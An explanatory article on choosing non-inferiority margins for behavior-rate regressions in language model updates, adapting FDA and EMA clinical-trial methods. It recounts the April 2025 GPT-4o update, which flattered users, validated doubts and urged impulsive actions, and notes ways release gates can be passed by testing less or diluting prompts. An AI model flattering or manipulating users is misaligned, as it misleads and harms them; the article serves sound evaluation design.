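# Setting tolerance margins for regressions in language model behavior rates

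## What a tolerance margin does in a release decision

A tolerance margin is a limit on how much more often an updated language model may show an unwanted behavior than the model it replaces. The developer sets the limit before testing and releases the update only if the results rule out an increase that large. Statisticians developed the method for clinical trials, to check that a new drug is at most slightly worse than an established one. Language models raise a similar problem because developers revise them often, and a revision that improves coding or mathematics can also make the model flatter users more (sycophancy) or state more falsehoods with confidence (hallucination). No finite test can show that two models misbehave exactly equally often, so the developer has to state how large a possible increase it will tolerate.

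### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the review before launch. Offline evaluations, which score a model on stored test prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behavior. The A/B test also looked good. In that test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's. But some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model reported that its behavior "felt" slightly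 off, though several were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy.

None of OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were working on related issues such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The company did have evaluations for hallucination and deception, but used them more to follow overall progress than to stop a launch. In April, OpenAI therefore had to weigh unquantified concerns about the model against favorable results that did not measure sycophancy. It relied on the favorable results, and later called that the wrong decision.

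*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds detail from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful for A/B testing. The winning version, known internally as HH, gave answers that users preferred and brought more of them back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH prolonged conversations and praised the user too readily, but it was overruled. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided to return to the previous version, GG, released in late March. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began the full rollback, which took about a day. GG was also a flawed baseline, since chief executive Sam Altman had complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was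 one of them.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It did not specify how large a regression would block a launch. Suppose a sycophancy evaluation had existed that April and had shown a small rise, well short of what users later complained about. The promise would not have settled whether to block the launch. Any two versions of a model will differ a little on almost any measure, so a rule that blocked every launch with a worse score would block many harmless ones.

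### The running example and its terms

In a hypothetical case, a deployed model gives sycophantic answers to 200 of 4,000 test prompts (5.0%), and a proposed update gives them to 224 of another 4,000 prompts (5.6%). The developer has to decide whether to release the update.

The *behavior rate* is the share of responses, on a stated set of prompts, that show a given unwanted behavior. The *incumbent* is the deployed model and the *candidate* is the proposed update. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), a paper on certifying what an update has changed, uses both terms in the same way. A *regression* is a true increase in the behavior rate from incumbent to candidate, which can differ from the observed increase because the 4,000 prompts are a sample. With a different 4,000, the incumbent might have scored 4.7% or 5.4%, so part or all of the observed gap of 0.6 percentage points could be due to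 chance.

A *confidence interval* expresses how much luck might have contributed. It is a range computed from the sample by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For the difference between two rates measured on separate sets of $n$ prompts each, the usual approximation is

$$(\hat p_C - \hat p_I) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_C(1-\hat p_C)+\hat p_I(1-\hat p_I)}{n}}$$

where $\hat p_C$ and $\hat p_I$ are the observed rates of the candidate and the incumbent. In the example the square root comes to about 0.5 points, so the interval runs from about −0.4 to 1.6 points. The data are compatible with a candidate slightly less sycophantic than the incumbent, and also with one whose sycophancy rate has risen by almost a third.

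### The non-inferiority test

The *tolerance margin* $m$ is the regression, fixed before testing, that the candidate must be shown to stay below. The clinical literature calls it the non-inferiority margin and the accompanying procedure a *non-inferiority test*. An ordinary significance test starts from the hypothesis that two things are the same and looks for evidence of a difference. A non-inferiority test starts from the hypothesis that the new thing is unacceptably worse:

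$$H_0:\; p_C - p_I \ge m \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\; p_C - p_I < m$$

Marley-Zagar, White and colleagues (2023) write the hypotheses this way in *artbin*, a paper on trial-planning software, for any unwanted event, such as death or, here, a sycophantic answer. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, say this kind of null hypothesis "seems backwards" because it asserts a difference, whereas a null hypothesis normally asserts that there is none. The reversal means that evidence must show any regression in the candidate to be smaller than the margin.

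The candidate passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the regression lies below the margin, so only the upper end matters. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) gives the same rule for drugs, with the signs reversed because higher scores are better there, and states its error rate. A candidate whose true regression equals the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, and a worse candidate has a smaller chance.

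In the running example, the upper end of the interval is 1.6 points, so the candidate fails with a margin of 1 point and passes with a margin of 2 points. The models, prompts and answers are the same in both cases, so the decision depends entirely on the margin the developer chose.

The candidate that fails the 1-point margin may be no worse than the incumbent, since zero lies inside the interval. The developer has learned only that testing 4,000 prompts per model did not rule out a regression of a full point. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, design their release procedure for this situation, with the developer keeping the incumbent when the evidence is insufficient.

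A candidate can also pass when the data show a regression. Suppose the developer had used 40,000 prompts per model and found the same two rates. The interval would shrink to about 0.3 to 0.9 points. The whole interval would be below 1, so the candidate would pass the 1-point margin. It would also be above zero, so the same data would show that sycophancy had increased. Schumi and Wittes list this among five possible outcomes of a non-inferiority trial, and observe that such a treatment is both "non-inferior" and "inferior". The labels are compatible because the developer decided beforehand to accept increases smaller than a point, and this increase is within that limit.

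### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Finding no significant increase in an ordinary significance test is not enough to justify releasing the candidate. The running example would pass such a test, because a gap of 0.6 points on 4,000 prompts per model gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.23, well above the conventional 0.05.

A smaller test makes this gate easier to pass. With 1,000 prompts per model and the same two rates, the interval widens to about −1.4 to 2.6 points, and the difference is even further from significance. With 100 prompts per model, a doubling of the sycophancy rate from 5% to 10% would go undetected about three times in four. A developer could get a doubtful model through by testing less. Under the non-inferiority rule, a smaller test makes the candidate less likely to pass, because a wider interval has a higher upper end.

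Zhang and colleagues put numbers on the contrast by simulating release decisions about a candidate that was slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. They compared three gates:

- The first gate releases the candidate if its measured score is within the tolerance, with no allowance for luck.
- The second, which they call "no detected harm", releases it unless the data show significantly that it is beyond the tolerance.
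- The third is a non-inferiority test with a 5% error target.

With 512 test examples, the first gate released the harmful candidate in 41% of trials, the second ("no detected harm") in 93%, and the third (the non-inferiority test) in 2.9%. When the evaluation was divided into 32 slices, such as separate tasks or user groups, and one slice was harmed, the "no detected harm" gate released the candidate in 99.7% of trials and the non-inferiority test in 2.6%. The second gate got worse because 32 slices give 32 chances of a false alarm, so it has to require stronger evidence of harm in each one. The scores were simulated, and the paper reports no results on real language model upgrades. But the effect comes from whether a gate requires evidence of harm or evidence that any harm is within the margin, so there is little reason to expect real data to remove it.

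OpenAI's decision in April 2025 resembled the "no detected harm" gate, though the company framed it as a weighing of evidence. It considered whether testers' impressions alone justified holding back an update with good metrics. This put the burden of proof on the people who suspected harm, and they had no measurement to support their case.

A second shortcut is to run a statistical test of whether the two models differ at all. *Where Did the Update Go?* points out that every useful update differs from its predecessor, so the answer is known in advance.

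### Why the margin cannot be zero

Setting $m = 0$ to tolerate no increase in sycophancy requires the candidate to be demonstrably *less* sycophantic than the incumbent, because it passes only if the entire interval lies below zero. In clinical trials, this is called a superiority test. Marley-Zagar and colleagues treat it as the default case of their software, with the margin at zero, and the European Medicines Agency describes it as a non-inferiority test with the margin reduced to zero.

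With a zero margin, the candidate in the running example could give at most 163 sycophantic answers in 4,000, against the incumbent's 200. A candidate exactly as good as the incumbent would pass only 2.5% of the time, and extra prompts would not help because they would only narrow the interval around zero. A developer who applied a zero margin to sycophancy, hallucination and a dozen other behaviors would have to prove an improvement on all of them before shipping any fix. A zero margin may be right for a behavior that the update was meant to reduce, but as a general condition of release it would block nearly every update, including harmless ones.

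### How many prompts a margin requires

A small positive margin is possible in principle but costs data. The standard calculation, as Dunn, Copas and Brocklehurst (2018), in *Superiority and non-inferiority*, describe it, assumes that the two treatments are in truth equally good and asks how large a sample makes it likely that the interval will exclude the margin. For two models with the same true behavior rate $p$, tested on separate sets of prompts, the number needed per model is

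$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 1.28)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and limits the chance of wrongly passing a candidate whose true regression equals the margin to 2.5%. The 1.28 gives 90% power, so a candidate whose true rate equals the incumbent's has a 90% chance of passing. The term $2p(1-p)$ is the combined sampling variance of one answer from each model. Because the formula divides by the square of the margin, halving the margin quadruples the number of answers needed.

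With $p$ = 5% and a margin of 1 point, the formula gives $10.5 \times 0.095 / 0.0001$, or about 10,000 prompts per model. A half-point margin requires about 40,000. The formula also matches Schumi and Wittes, who list about 2,100 patients per group for a 50% success rate and a 5-point margin. Many drug trials need far fewer patients because their margins are much wider. For example, the treatment trial behind *Impact of vaginal microbiota on the clinical efficacy and long-term recurrence* needed 127 people per group at 80% power, with an expected response rate of about 91% and a 10-point margin. For a model with a 5% sycophancy rate, a 10-point margin would allow the rate to triple to 15%.

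The next table applies the arithmetic to the running example, where the incumbent gave 200 sycophantic answers in 4,000.

| Margin | Most sycophantic answers in 4,000 with which the candidate passes | Chance that an equally good candidate passes with 4,000 prompts per model | Prompts per model for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 163 | 2.5% | no number is enough |
| 0.5 points | 182 | about 18% | about 40,000 |
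| 1 point | 201 | about 54% | about 10,000 |
| 2 points | 240 | about 98% | about 2,500 |

The tolerance in the 1-point row is impractical with 4,000 prompts per model because sampling error uses up nearly the whole margin. A developer who sets this tolerance will in practice reject any candidate that gives more than one extra sycophantic answer. An equally good candidate will pass only about half the time.

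The required sample size also depends on the assumption that the true rates are equal. If the candidate's true rate is better, at 4.5% against 5.0%, about 4,200 prompts per model are enough for the 1-point margin. If it is half a point worse, which the developer has declared acceptable, the test needs about 42,000 prompts per model. The formula is also an approximation that breaks down for very rare behaviors. *Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* gives it on the condition that the rates do not approach 0% or 100%.

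Giving both models the same prompts usually produces a more precise comparison from the same number of prompts. A prompt that draws flattery from one version will often draw it from the other, and this shared variation cancels when the developer compares the models prompt by prompt. If both models in the example had answered the same 4,000 prompts, and 150 of those prompts had drawn sycophancy from both, the interval would narrow to between about 0.1 and 1.1 points. The candidate would still narrowly fail the 1-point margin, but the developer would now have statistically significant evidence of a regression that the unpaired test missed. Zhang and colleagues include paired comparison in their procedure for this reason. Very small tests can remain too imprecise even with pairing. When they applied the procedure to small networks that recognize handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 test images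 per digit, a tolerance of 3 points and a deliberately cautious interval, every proposed update failed, including some with higher average accuracy than the current model.

### What can undermine the test

The 2.5% error rate holds for one candidate tested once. Developers often have several, as OpenAI did with HH and the alternatives to it. If each takes the same test and the developer releases any that passes, the chance that at least one passes by luck grows with each candidate. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, all slightly beyond the tolerance, and found that using an uncorrected test led to the release of a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the permitted error rate by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. A simpler remedy is to choose the candidate on one set of prompts and test it on another.

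Careless measurement also favors the candidate. Schumi and Wittes imagine a trial with a botched randomization, in which both groups end up as the same mixture of patients on the old drug and the new. The trial would find no difference between the groups, so the new drug would fail a test of superiority but pass a test of non-inferiority. A set of prompts that rarely elicits the unwanted behavior has a similar effect on a comparison of language models. If three quarters of the 4,000 prompts in the running example were plain arithmetic questions, on which neither model is sycophantic, the counts of sycophantic responses might fall to 50 and 56. The candidate would still be 12% more sycophantic than the incumbent, but the upper end of the interval would drop to about 0.65 points, and the candidate would pass the 1-point margin that it failed before. A margin is therefore meaningful only for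 a stated set of prompts.

A developer may also be tempted to pick the margin after seeing the results. Someone who already knows that the interval ends at 1.6 can always find reasons for a margin of 2. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages setting or changing a margin afterwards, because it is hard to convince anyone that the data did not drive the choice.

Dunn and colleagues object more fundamentally that the pass mark distracts from the estimate. They cite SECOND-LINE, an HIV trial with a margin of 12 points. The new regimen's success rate was 1.8 points higher than the old one's, with an interval from 4.7 points worse to 8.3 points better. The investigators reported that the new regimen met the criterion for non-inferiority. Dunn and colleagues considered the 12-point margin arbitrary and the lower bound of 4.7 points worse the useful finding. Their objection is reasonable,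 because a developer who publishes "−0.4 to 1.6 points" tells readers more than one who publishes "passed". But it applies to research that informs many later decisions by other people. They accept preset margins for drug licensing, where a regulator has to say yes or no, and a model release is much closer to that. A developer can also fix the margin in advance and still publish the interval.

Fixing a margin in advance does not make it a good one. The sample-size formula can also be solved for the margin, and with 4,000 prompts per model and a 5% rate, a margin of about 1.6 points gives 90% power. (This matches the upper end of the interval in the example only by coincidence.) A developer could adopt 1.6 points for that reason and still follow every other rule. Schumi and Wittes describe clinical investigators doing much the same when they work out how large a trial they can afford and justify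 the margin afterwards. The European Medicines Agency rejects this practice and asks sponsors who cannot run a large enough trial to admit that they cannot show what they set out to show. A margin chosen this way reflects the testing budget, not how much extra flattery users should have to put up with. The reason for the margin, its *anchor*, has to be a fact or judgment from outside the test. For drugs, it comes largely from earlier trials against placebo.

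## How clinical trials derive a margin from placebo history

A trial can show that a new drug is at most slightly worse than an established one without showing that the new drug works. If the established drug had no effect on the patients in that trial, an ineffective new drug would match it. Under US regulations dating from 1985, a sponsor that reports similar results for two drugs should explain why both worked, since similar results could also mean that neither did.

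Researchers usually run a non-inferiority trial because they cannot ethically give patients a placebo when an effective treatment prevents death or irreversible harm. The trial therefore compares the new drug only with the established one, the *comparator*. Evidence of how the comparator performs against placebo has to come from older trials.

The inference is a subtraction. Write $T$, $C$ and $P$ for the average outcomes on the new drug, the comparator and placebo, with higher values better:

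$$T - P = (C - P) - (C - T)$$

The older trials measure $C - P$, the comparator's effect over placebo, and the new trial measures $C - T$, the loss from using the new drug instead of the comparator. If the comparator beats placebo by 10 points and the new drug does less than 10 points worse than the comparator, the new drug must have some effect.

The European Medicines Agency calls a drug's effect over placebo its *absolute efficacy* and its performance against the comparator its *relative efficacy*. Regulators typically use non-inferiority trials to establish absolute efficacy, so a drug can pass and still be clearly less effective than its comparator.

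### From old trials to a margin

The American rules are in FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration that defines two margins. *M1* is a cautious estimate of the comparator's whole effect over placebo, and so the largest margin that still implies that the new drug works. *M2* is a smaller margin that keeps a clinically acceptable part of that effect. (The guidance does not cover margins for side effects.)

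To find M1, the sponsor pools every relevant randomized trial of the comparator against placebo in a meta-analysis, which is a weighted average of the trials' results. The sponsor has to include trials in which the comparator failed, because leaving one out without a very good reason would exaggerate the comparator's effect and make the margin too wide. If the results vary more than chance would explain, the sponsor should use a pooling method that accounts for the variation, which makes M1 smaller.

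In an invented example from the European Medicines Agency, the pooled effect is 13 points on a health scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 16. The sponsor uses the lower end, 10, as M1. Using 13 would be risky because an estimate is about as likely to be above the true effect as below it, and a useless drug can pass if M1 is larger than the true effect.

The sponsor then chooses the *preserved fraction* $f$, the share of the comparator's effect over placebo that the trial must show the new drug to keep. With a preserved fraction of 60%, the margin is

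$$M_2 = (1 - f)\,M_1 = (1 - 0.6) \times 10 = 4$$

In the agency's example, the new drug scores 5 points better than the comparator, with an interval from 1 point worse to 11 points better. The worst result in that interval, a loss of 1 point, is well within the margin of 4, so the drug passes. A drug that passes at this margin keeps at least 60% of the comparator's effect, because a loss of 4 from an effect of 10 leaves 6. The share is larger if the comparator's true effect is larger, so with a true effect of 13, a loss of 4 leaves 9 points, or 69%.

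FDA enforces M1 more strictly than M2. It treats a trial that fails to rule out a loss of M1 like a placebo-controlled trial without a significant result, and would rarely accept it as evidence that the drug works. M2 is a matter of clinical judgment, so FDA may still accept a trial that set out to show that a drug keeps 50% of the effect but shows only 48%. M2 can never be larger than M1, even where doctors would consider a larger loss harmless, because a drug could then lose all of a comparator's small effect and still fall within the margin.

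Margins that preserve half the effect have become usual in trials that count heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. Antibiotics have much larger effects, and sponsors of antibiotic trials commonly use a margin of 10 to 15 percentage points without deriving it from a fraction of the effect.

### A worked case: ximelagatran and warfarin

FDA applies the method to SPORTIF V, a trial of the anticoagulant ximelagatran in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. The trial compared ximelagatran with warfarin, an established anticoagulant. Six trials published between 1989 and 1993 had compared warfarin with placebo. Patients on warfarin had fewer strokes and related events in all six, and significantly fewer in five. In the pooled results, their event rate was 0.361 times the placebo rate, with an interval from 0.248 to 0.527.

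The effect is a ratio, where 1 means no effect, so the cautious end of the interval is the end nearest 1. At that end, warfarin cuts the event rate to 0.527 of the placebo rate, so patients on placebo have 1/0.527 = 1.898 times as many events as patients on warfarin, and M1 is 1.898. On this estimate, a new drug with about 90% more events than warfarin would be no better than placebo.

The preserved fraction was 50%. Because ratios multiply, half of the effect is the square root of 1.898, so M2 is 1.378.

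SPORTIF V found 1.39 times as many events on ximelagatran as on warfarin, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The upper end lies above both margins, so the trial did not show that ximelagatran keeps half of warfarin's effect, or even that it has any effect. The trial's imprecision contributed to this result. If the two drugs had produced the same event rate, an interval of the same relative width would have reached about 1.53, which is above M2.

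### The fixed-margin and synthesis methods

The procedure described so far is the *fixed-margin method*, also called the 95%-95% method because it uses one 95% interval for the old trials and another for the new one. The *synthesis method* uses the same data in a single calculation. It treats the old and new results as if they came from one randomized trial and estimates how the new drug would have compared with placebo.

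Let $\hat e$ be the comparator's estimated effect over placebo, with standard error $SE_H$ from the historical trials, and let $\hat d$ be the new drug's estimated loss against the comparator, with standard error $SE_N$ from the new trial. In both methods the new drug passes if the test statistic is below −1.96:

$$Z_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{\hat d - (1-f)\,\hat e}{SE_N + (1-f)\,SE_H} \qquad\qquad Z_{\text{synthesis}} = \frac{\hat d - (1-f)\,\hat e}{\sqrt{SE_N^2 + (1-f)^2\,SE_H^2}}$$

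Both methods have the same numerator, which compares the observed loss with the loss that the preserved fraction allows. The denominators differ because the fixed-margin method takes the unfavorable end of each interval separately, as if the old trials and the new one had all erred in the unfavorable direction. The synthesis method uses the ordinary rule for combining independent errors, which gives a smaller total.

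For ratios, the calculation uses logarithms. The FDA estimates ximelagatran's loss at 0.329 (standard error 0.216) and warfarin's effect at 1.02 (standard error 0.154). With $f$ = 0.5, the test statistic is −0.618 for the fixed-margin method and −0.789 for the synthesis method, so ximelagatran fails both tests.

The two methods disagree, however, on whether ximelagatran has any effect at all. Setting $f$ to zero in the same formulas gives about −1.9 for the fixed-margin method, a narrow failure, and about −2.6 for the synthesis method, a clear pass. On the synthesis calculation, ximelagatran roughly halves the event rate compared with placebo. (FDA's standard error of 0.154 for warfarin is smaller than the 0.19 or so implied by the interval from 0.248 to 0.527. Using 0.19 moves all four statistics closer to zero but changes none of the verdicts.)

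The fixed-margin and synthesis methods both have a nominal error rate of 2.5%, but the rate refers to different errors. In the fixed-margin method, as in any non-inferiority test, it is the chance of accepting a drug whose true loss equals the margin. The European Medicines Agency points out that this is not the error rate of the indirect comparison with placebo, because the old trials used to set the margin were also subject to chance. The synthesis method aims to limit the error rate of the whole inference, including the old data, to 2.5%.

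If the comparator's effect has not changed, the fixed-margin method is stricter than the synthesis method. When the old and new standard errors are equal and the margin is M1, a drug no better than placebo has only about a 0.3% chance of passing. The FDA wants this extra caution when the question is whether a drug works at all, so it recommends the fixed-margin method for M1 but accepts the synthesis method for M2. The European Medicines Agency will consider the synthesis method for absolute efficacy if the sponsor justifies it well.

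A practical drawback of the synthesis method is that it produces no margin on the scale of the outcome. The sponsor can fix the preserved fraction in advance, but the largest loss the test allows also depends on the precision of the new trial, which nobody knows until the trial is over. In the European example, the historical estimate is 13 with a standard error of about 1.53, and the preserved fraction is 60%. With the agency's standard error of 3.06 for the new trial, the synthesis test is equivalent to a fixed margin of about 5.1 points. A larger trial with a standard error of 0.5 would lower the equivalent margin to about 4.6, and an extremely large trial would bring it close to 4, the fixed-margin value. Before the trial, doctors can therefore approve only a percentage, because they have no stated loss to judge as acceptable or unacceptable for patients.

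### The constancy assumption

Both methods depend on the *constancy assumption*, that the comparator's effect over placebo is the same in the new trial as it was in the historical trials. The new trial cannot test this directly because it has no placebo group. The FDA describes the uncertainty about this assumption as scientific and largely unquantifiable, unlike the sampling error that a confidence interval measures.

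New treatments can undermine the assumption that a drug still has the effect it had in past trials. Repeated trials showed that ACE inhibitors reduce deaths from heart failure when doctors add them to diuretics and, often, digoxin. Since then, beta blockers and spironolactone have also become standard treatments. FDA says it is unknown whether ACE inhibitors still have the same effect in patients who take these newer drugs. A margin based on the old trials could be larger than the whole effect ACE inhibitors have today.

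A margin based on old placebo trials can become outdated, as FDA found with clot-dissolving drugs. In old trials, mortality among heart attack patients was 2.6 percentage points lower on streptokinase than on placebo, with a cautious estimate of 2.1 points. FDA required evidence that a new drug, reteplase, kept at least half of the 2.1-point benefit, so the reteplase trial had to rule out a mortality increase of 1.05 points over streptokinase. The trial did so, and FDA approved the drug. But mortality in the placebo groups had been falling as general care improved. Even if streptokinase still prevented the same proportion of deaths, it now prevented fewer of them, so 2.1 points overstated its effect. For later drugs of this type, FDA based the margin on the ratio of death rates, which seemed more stable.

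Sponsors can check constancy only indirectly, by comparing the patients, doses, other treatments and outcome definitions in the old and new trials. The warfarin evidence was mixed. About 81% of the SPORTIF V patients had a history of high blood pressure, against 32% to 55% in the six older trials. But one of the older trials admitted only patients with a recent stroke or a brief stroke-like attack. Its patients had far more strokes than those in the other trials, yet warfarin reduced their risk by a similar proportion, which FDA found fairly reassuring.

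The preserved fraction offers some protection if the assumption is wrong. Suppose the comparator in the European example once beat placebo by 13 points but now beats it by only 7. With M1 as the margin, a large enough trial could pass a drug that is 8 points worse than the comparator, and therefore 1 point worse than placebo. With a margin of 4, any drug truly within the margin still beats placebo by more than 3 points. That margin stops guaranteeing an effect over placebo only if the comparator's own effect has fallen below 4 points, less than a third of the original estimate. But it already fails to guarantee that a drug keeps 60% of the comparator's effect, since a drug that loses 4 of the 7 points keeps only 43%.

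The European Medicines Agency therefore expects sponsors to preserve clearly more than 0% of the comparator's effect, even when they only aim to show that the drug beats placebo. The larger standard error in the fixed-margin method also gives some protection, but the amount depends on the new trial and might be too small. The synthesis method lacks this protection, so the agency considers it necessary to preserve a substantial fraction of the effect when using that method. It also asks sponsors to check after the trial whether the comparator performed as it had in earlier trials. If it did not, the margin may no longer be valid.

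### When the history supplies no margin

A margin can't be derived this way if the placebo trials never clearly established the comparator's effect. FDA gives the example of aspirin for preventing death after a heart attack. Five of six large placebo-controlled trials favored aspirin, but in the sixth and largest, 10.9% of patients on aspirin died, against 9.7% on placebo. The pooled ratio of death rates was 0.86, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.08. The cautious end of that interval implies that aspirin has no benefit, so even a trial showing that a new drug is at most slightly worse than aspirin would not show that the drug works. FDA also rejects leaving out the sixth trial unless there is a scientific reason other than its result.

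In other fields, such as depression, anxiety, insomnia and pain, well-run trials often fail to distinguish an effective drug from placebo. If two such drugs look alike in a new trial, that trial may have failed in the same way. A trial that fails in this way lacks *assay sensitivity*, the ability to detect a difference of a given size if one exists. The European Medicines Agency advises against running a non-inferiority trial without a placebo group when assay sensitivity is doubtful from the start.

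A margin can sometimes be set without placebo-controlled trials. For bacterial pneumonia caught outside hospital, FDA had only observational records, the latest from the 1960s. Mortality was between 31% and 82% among untreated patients, though the highest figure came from just 17 people, and between 5% and 17% among patients on antibacterial drugs. FDA could not calculate M1 from these records in the usual way, but the gap was so large that a drug within 10 percentage points of an existing antibiotic would clearly be better than no treatment. FDA accepted a margin of about 10 points because of this gap and a clinical judgment that the loss was tolerable.

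This reasoning works only when the treatment effect is very large. If 40% of patients had historically recovered without treatment and 55% with it, the FDA would not accept 15 points as M1, because a different definition of the disease or better supportive care could easily produce a gap that size.

### The dispute over the preserved fraction

M1 comes from data, but the preserved fraction is a choice. When FDA published its draft guidance in 2010, the European Federation of Statisticians in the Pharmaceutical Industry (EFSPI) objected in *Comments on Draft FDA "Guidance for Industry"* that companies with different clinical advisers would arrive at different values of M2. Huitfeldt and Hummel (2011) restated EFSPI's case in *The draft FDA guideline on non-inferiority clinical trials*, calling the choice of fraction subjective and probably poorly understood in many cases.

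Huitfeldt and Hummel also saw a double standard. A drug in a placebo-controlled trial has to show only that its effect is greater than zero, while a drug in a non-inferiority trial also has to keep a large part of another drug's effect. Approval could therefore depend on which drug came first. Suppose one drug for a disease has an effect of 10 points and another has an effect of 4. The weaker drug can win approval against placebo if it comes first, but regulators will turn it down if it comes second and has to preserve half of the stronger drug's effect. Huitfeldt and Hummel accepted that some treatments might need to preserve part of an existing drug's effect, but thought this should depend on whether an effective therapy exists, not on the design of the trial.

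Another complaint was that the M2 test uses the unfavorable end of a drug's confidence interval instead of the best estimate. Ximelagatran, for example, failed a test that required it to keep half of warfarin's effect, even though the best estimate was that it kept about two thirds, measured on the logarithmic scale.

EFSPI wanted FDA to require only M1 and to recommend the synthesis method. Its members work in the industry that pays for the trials, so they had an interest in the outcome. In the European example, widening the margin from 4 to 10 would reduce the number of patients needed by a factor of about six. Their argument about the order of approval is still sound.

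FDA kept M2 in the final guidance, mainly for an ethical reason. Sponsors leave out the placebo group because patients with a serious illness should not have to go without the comparator's benefit. FDA sees little sense in then approving a drug that deprives later patients of most of that benefit. It also cites a 1995 US government policy statement that new treatments for life-threatening diseases, or for contagious diseases with serious consequences for others, should be as effective as the approved alternatives. These reasons only partly answer the charge of a double standard, because a weak drug that was approved first would stay on the market.

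The ethical argument explains why a drug should keep a substantial part of the effect, but not why that part should be half. FDA admits that 50% is typical at least partly because preserving more would require impractically large trials. It says sponsors of cardiovascular trials rarely preserve more than half, even where doing so might be clinically reasonable. The practical limit on trial size therefore influences M2 even in the best-developed version of the method.

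European regulators keep the fraction mainly as protection against a failure of constancy. Huitfeldt and Hummel had agreed that this risk justified some caution, but they wanted sponsors to build it into M1. According to EFSPI, the older European guideline on margins rejected using a percentage of the comparator's effect over placebo, even when the aim was only to show that a new drug would have beaten placebo. The European Medicines Agency's *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials*, which was released for consultation in November 2025 and is to replace the older guideline, accepts a percentage for this purpose. Consultation closed on May 31, 2026, and the guideline's web page still listed it as a draft in August.

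The European Medicines Agency does not accept a percentage of the comparator's effect alone as proof that a loss is clinically acceptable. If a comparator prevents many deaths, a margin of half its effect could allow many of those deaths to occur, and the placebo trials do not show that this is tolerable. To justify a margin for relative efficacy, a sponsor has to explain what the loss would mean for patients. The agency suggests looking at earlier trials in which doctors judged a difference of a given size to be irrelevant, and consulting experts or patient representatives where such evidence is sparse.

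## Why behavior rates have no placebo anchor

To derive a sycophancy margin the way the FDA derived one from the warfarin trials, a developer needs an equivalent of placebo. Its behavior rate would have to be measurable and fairly stable, and beating it would have to show that a release is acceptable, much as beating placebo shows that a drug works.

Measurement is easier for developers than for drug companies. The European Medicines Agency considers a trial with three groups (new drug, comparator and placebo) scientifically ideal but often hard to justify ethically. Running a flattering model on stored prompts harms nobody, so a developer can test a reference model, the incumbent and the candidate on the same prompts in the same week. The developer then doesn't need to assume that an old result still holds. The harder problem is finding a reference whose rate is relevant to what users should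 accept.

### What could stand in for placebo

The literal equivalent of a placebo is having no assistant, but a behavior rate is a share of responses, and without an assistant there are no responses to count. If the developer calls the rate zero, the incumbent is 5 points worse than the reference and has no benefit for the candidate to preserve. Warfarin has a benefit to preserve because it prevents strokes, whereas sycophancy is a side effect of having an assistant. The developer could instead compare people with and without the assistant, for example by how often they end up believing something false, but that would be a study of harm to users.

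A person answering the same 4,000 prompts would at least produce a rate, but it would depend on the person, since a close friend, a paid consultant and a stranger on a forum are unlikely to flatter equally often. For hallucination, the rate would also depend on whether the person could look things up and on who checked the answers. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), human checkers agreed with the company's automated grader on whether claims were factual only 75% of the time. A human rate could be a sensible target for a product whose users would otherwise have asked that person, but it is a poor basis for judging an update. If people flattered on 12% of the prompts, that would not justify letting a model slide from 5% toward 12%. If they flattered on 3%, the model would already be above the human rate, and the method would give no margin.

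A *base model* has learned only to continue text and has not had the further training, called post-training, that turns it into an assistant. Given a question, it may continue with more questions or imitate a forum thread. The tester therefore has to wrap each prompt in a format that draws out an answer, and the measured rate will vary with the format. It is also unclear whether the base model would be more sycophantic than the incumbent, because post-training can itself cause sycophancy. OpenAI believes that its changes before the April 2025 update weakened the main training reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Rewards based on user feedback, which can favor agreeable answers, probably made the shift larger. If the base model were less sycophantic than the incumbent, M1 would not exist. If it were more sycophantic, beating it would show only that the candidate improves on a model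 nobody would release as an assistant.

A known bad release, such as that GPT-4o update, is easier to use. A developer that keeps a copy can run it on any set of prompts, and its behavior rate on a fixed set should change little. However, a worse failure would give the developer a wider margin. OpenAI also withdrew that update within days, so doing better than it is a very low bar for a release.

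A withdrawn model can still serve another purpose of a placebo, which is to show whether a test can detect a real difference. In a three-group trial, comparing the established drug with placebo shows whether the trial has this ability, called assay sensitivity. If the April 2025 version does not score clearly worse than a less sycophantic one on a sycophancy evaluation, then finding little difference between an incumbent and a candidate on the same prompts is not reassuring.

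The most plausible substitute for a placebo is the incumbent without its *mitigation*, the specific training meant to reduce the behavior. The two models would otherwise be the same, so the difference between their rates would be the effect of the mitigation, much as the difference between warfarin and placebo is the effect of warfarin. Measuring this effect may require an extra training run. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward during post-training, so an unmitigated version would have to be trained separately without that reward. The unmitigated rate would also be specific to one generation of models, because it depends on everything else in the training. But a rate below this reference would at least show that the mitigation still works.

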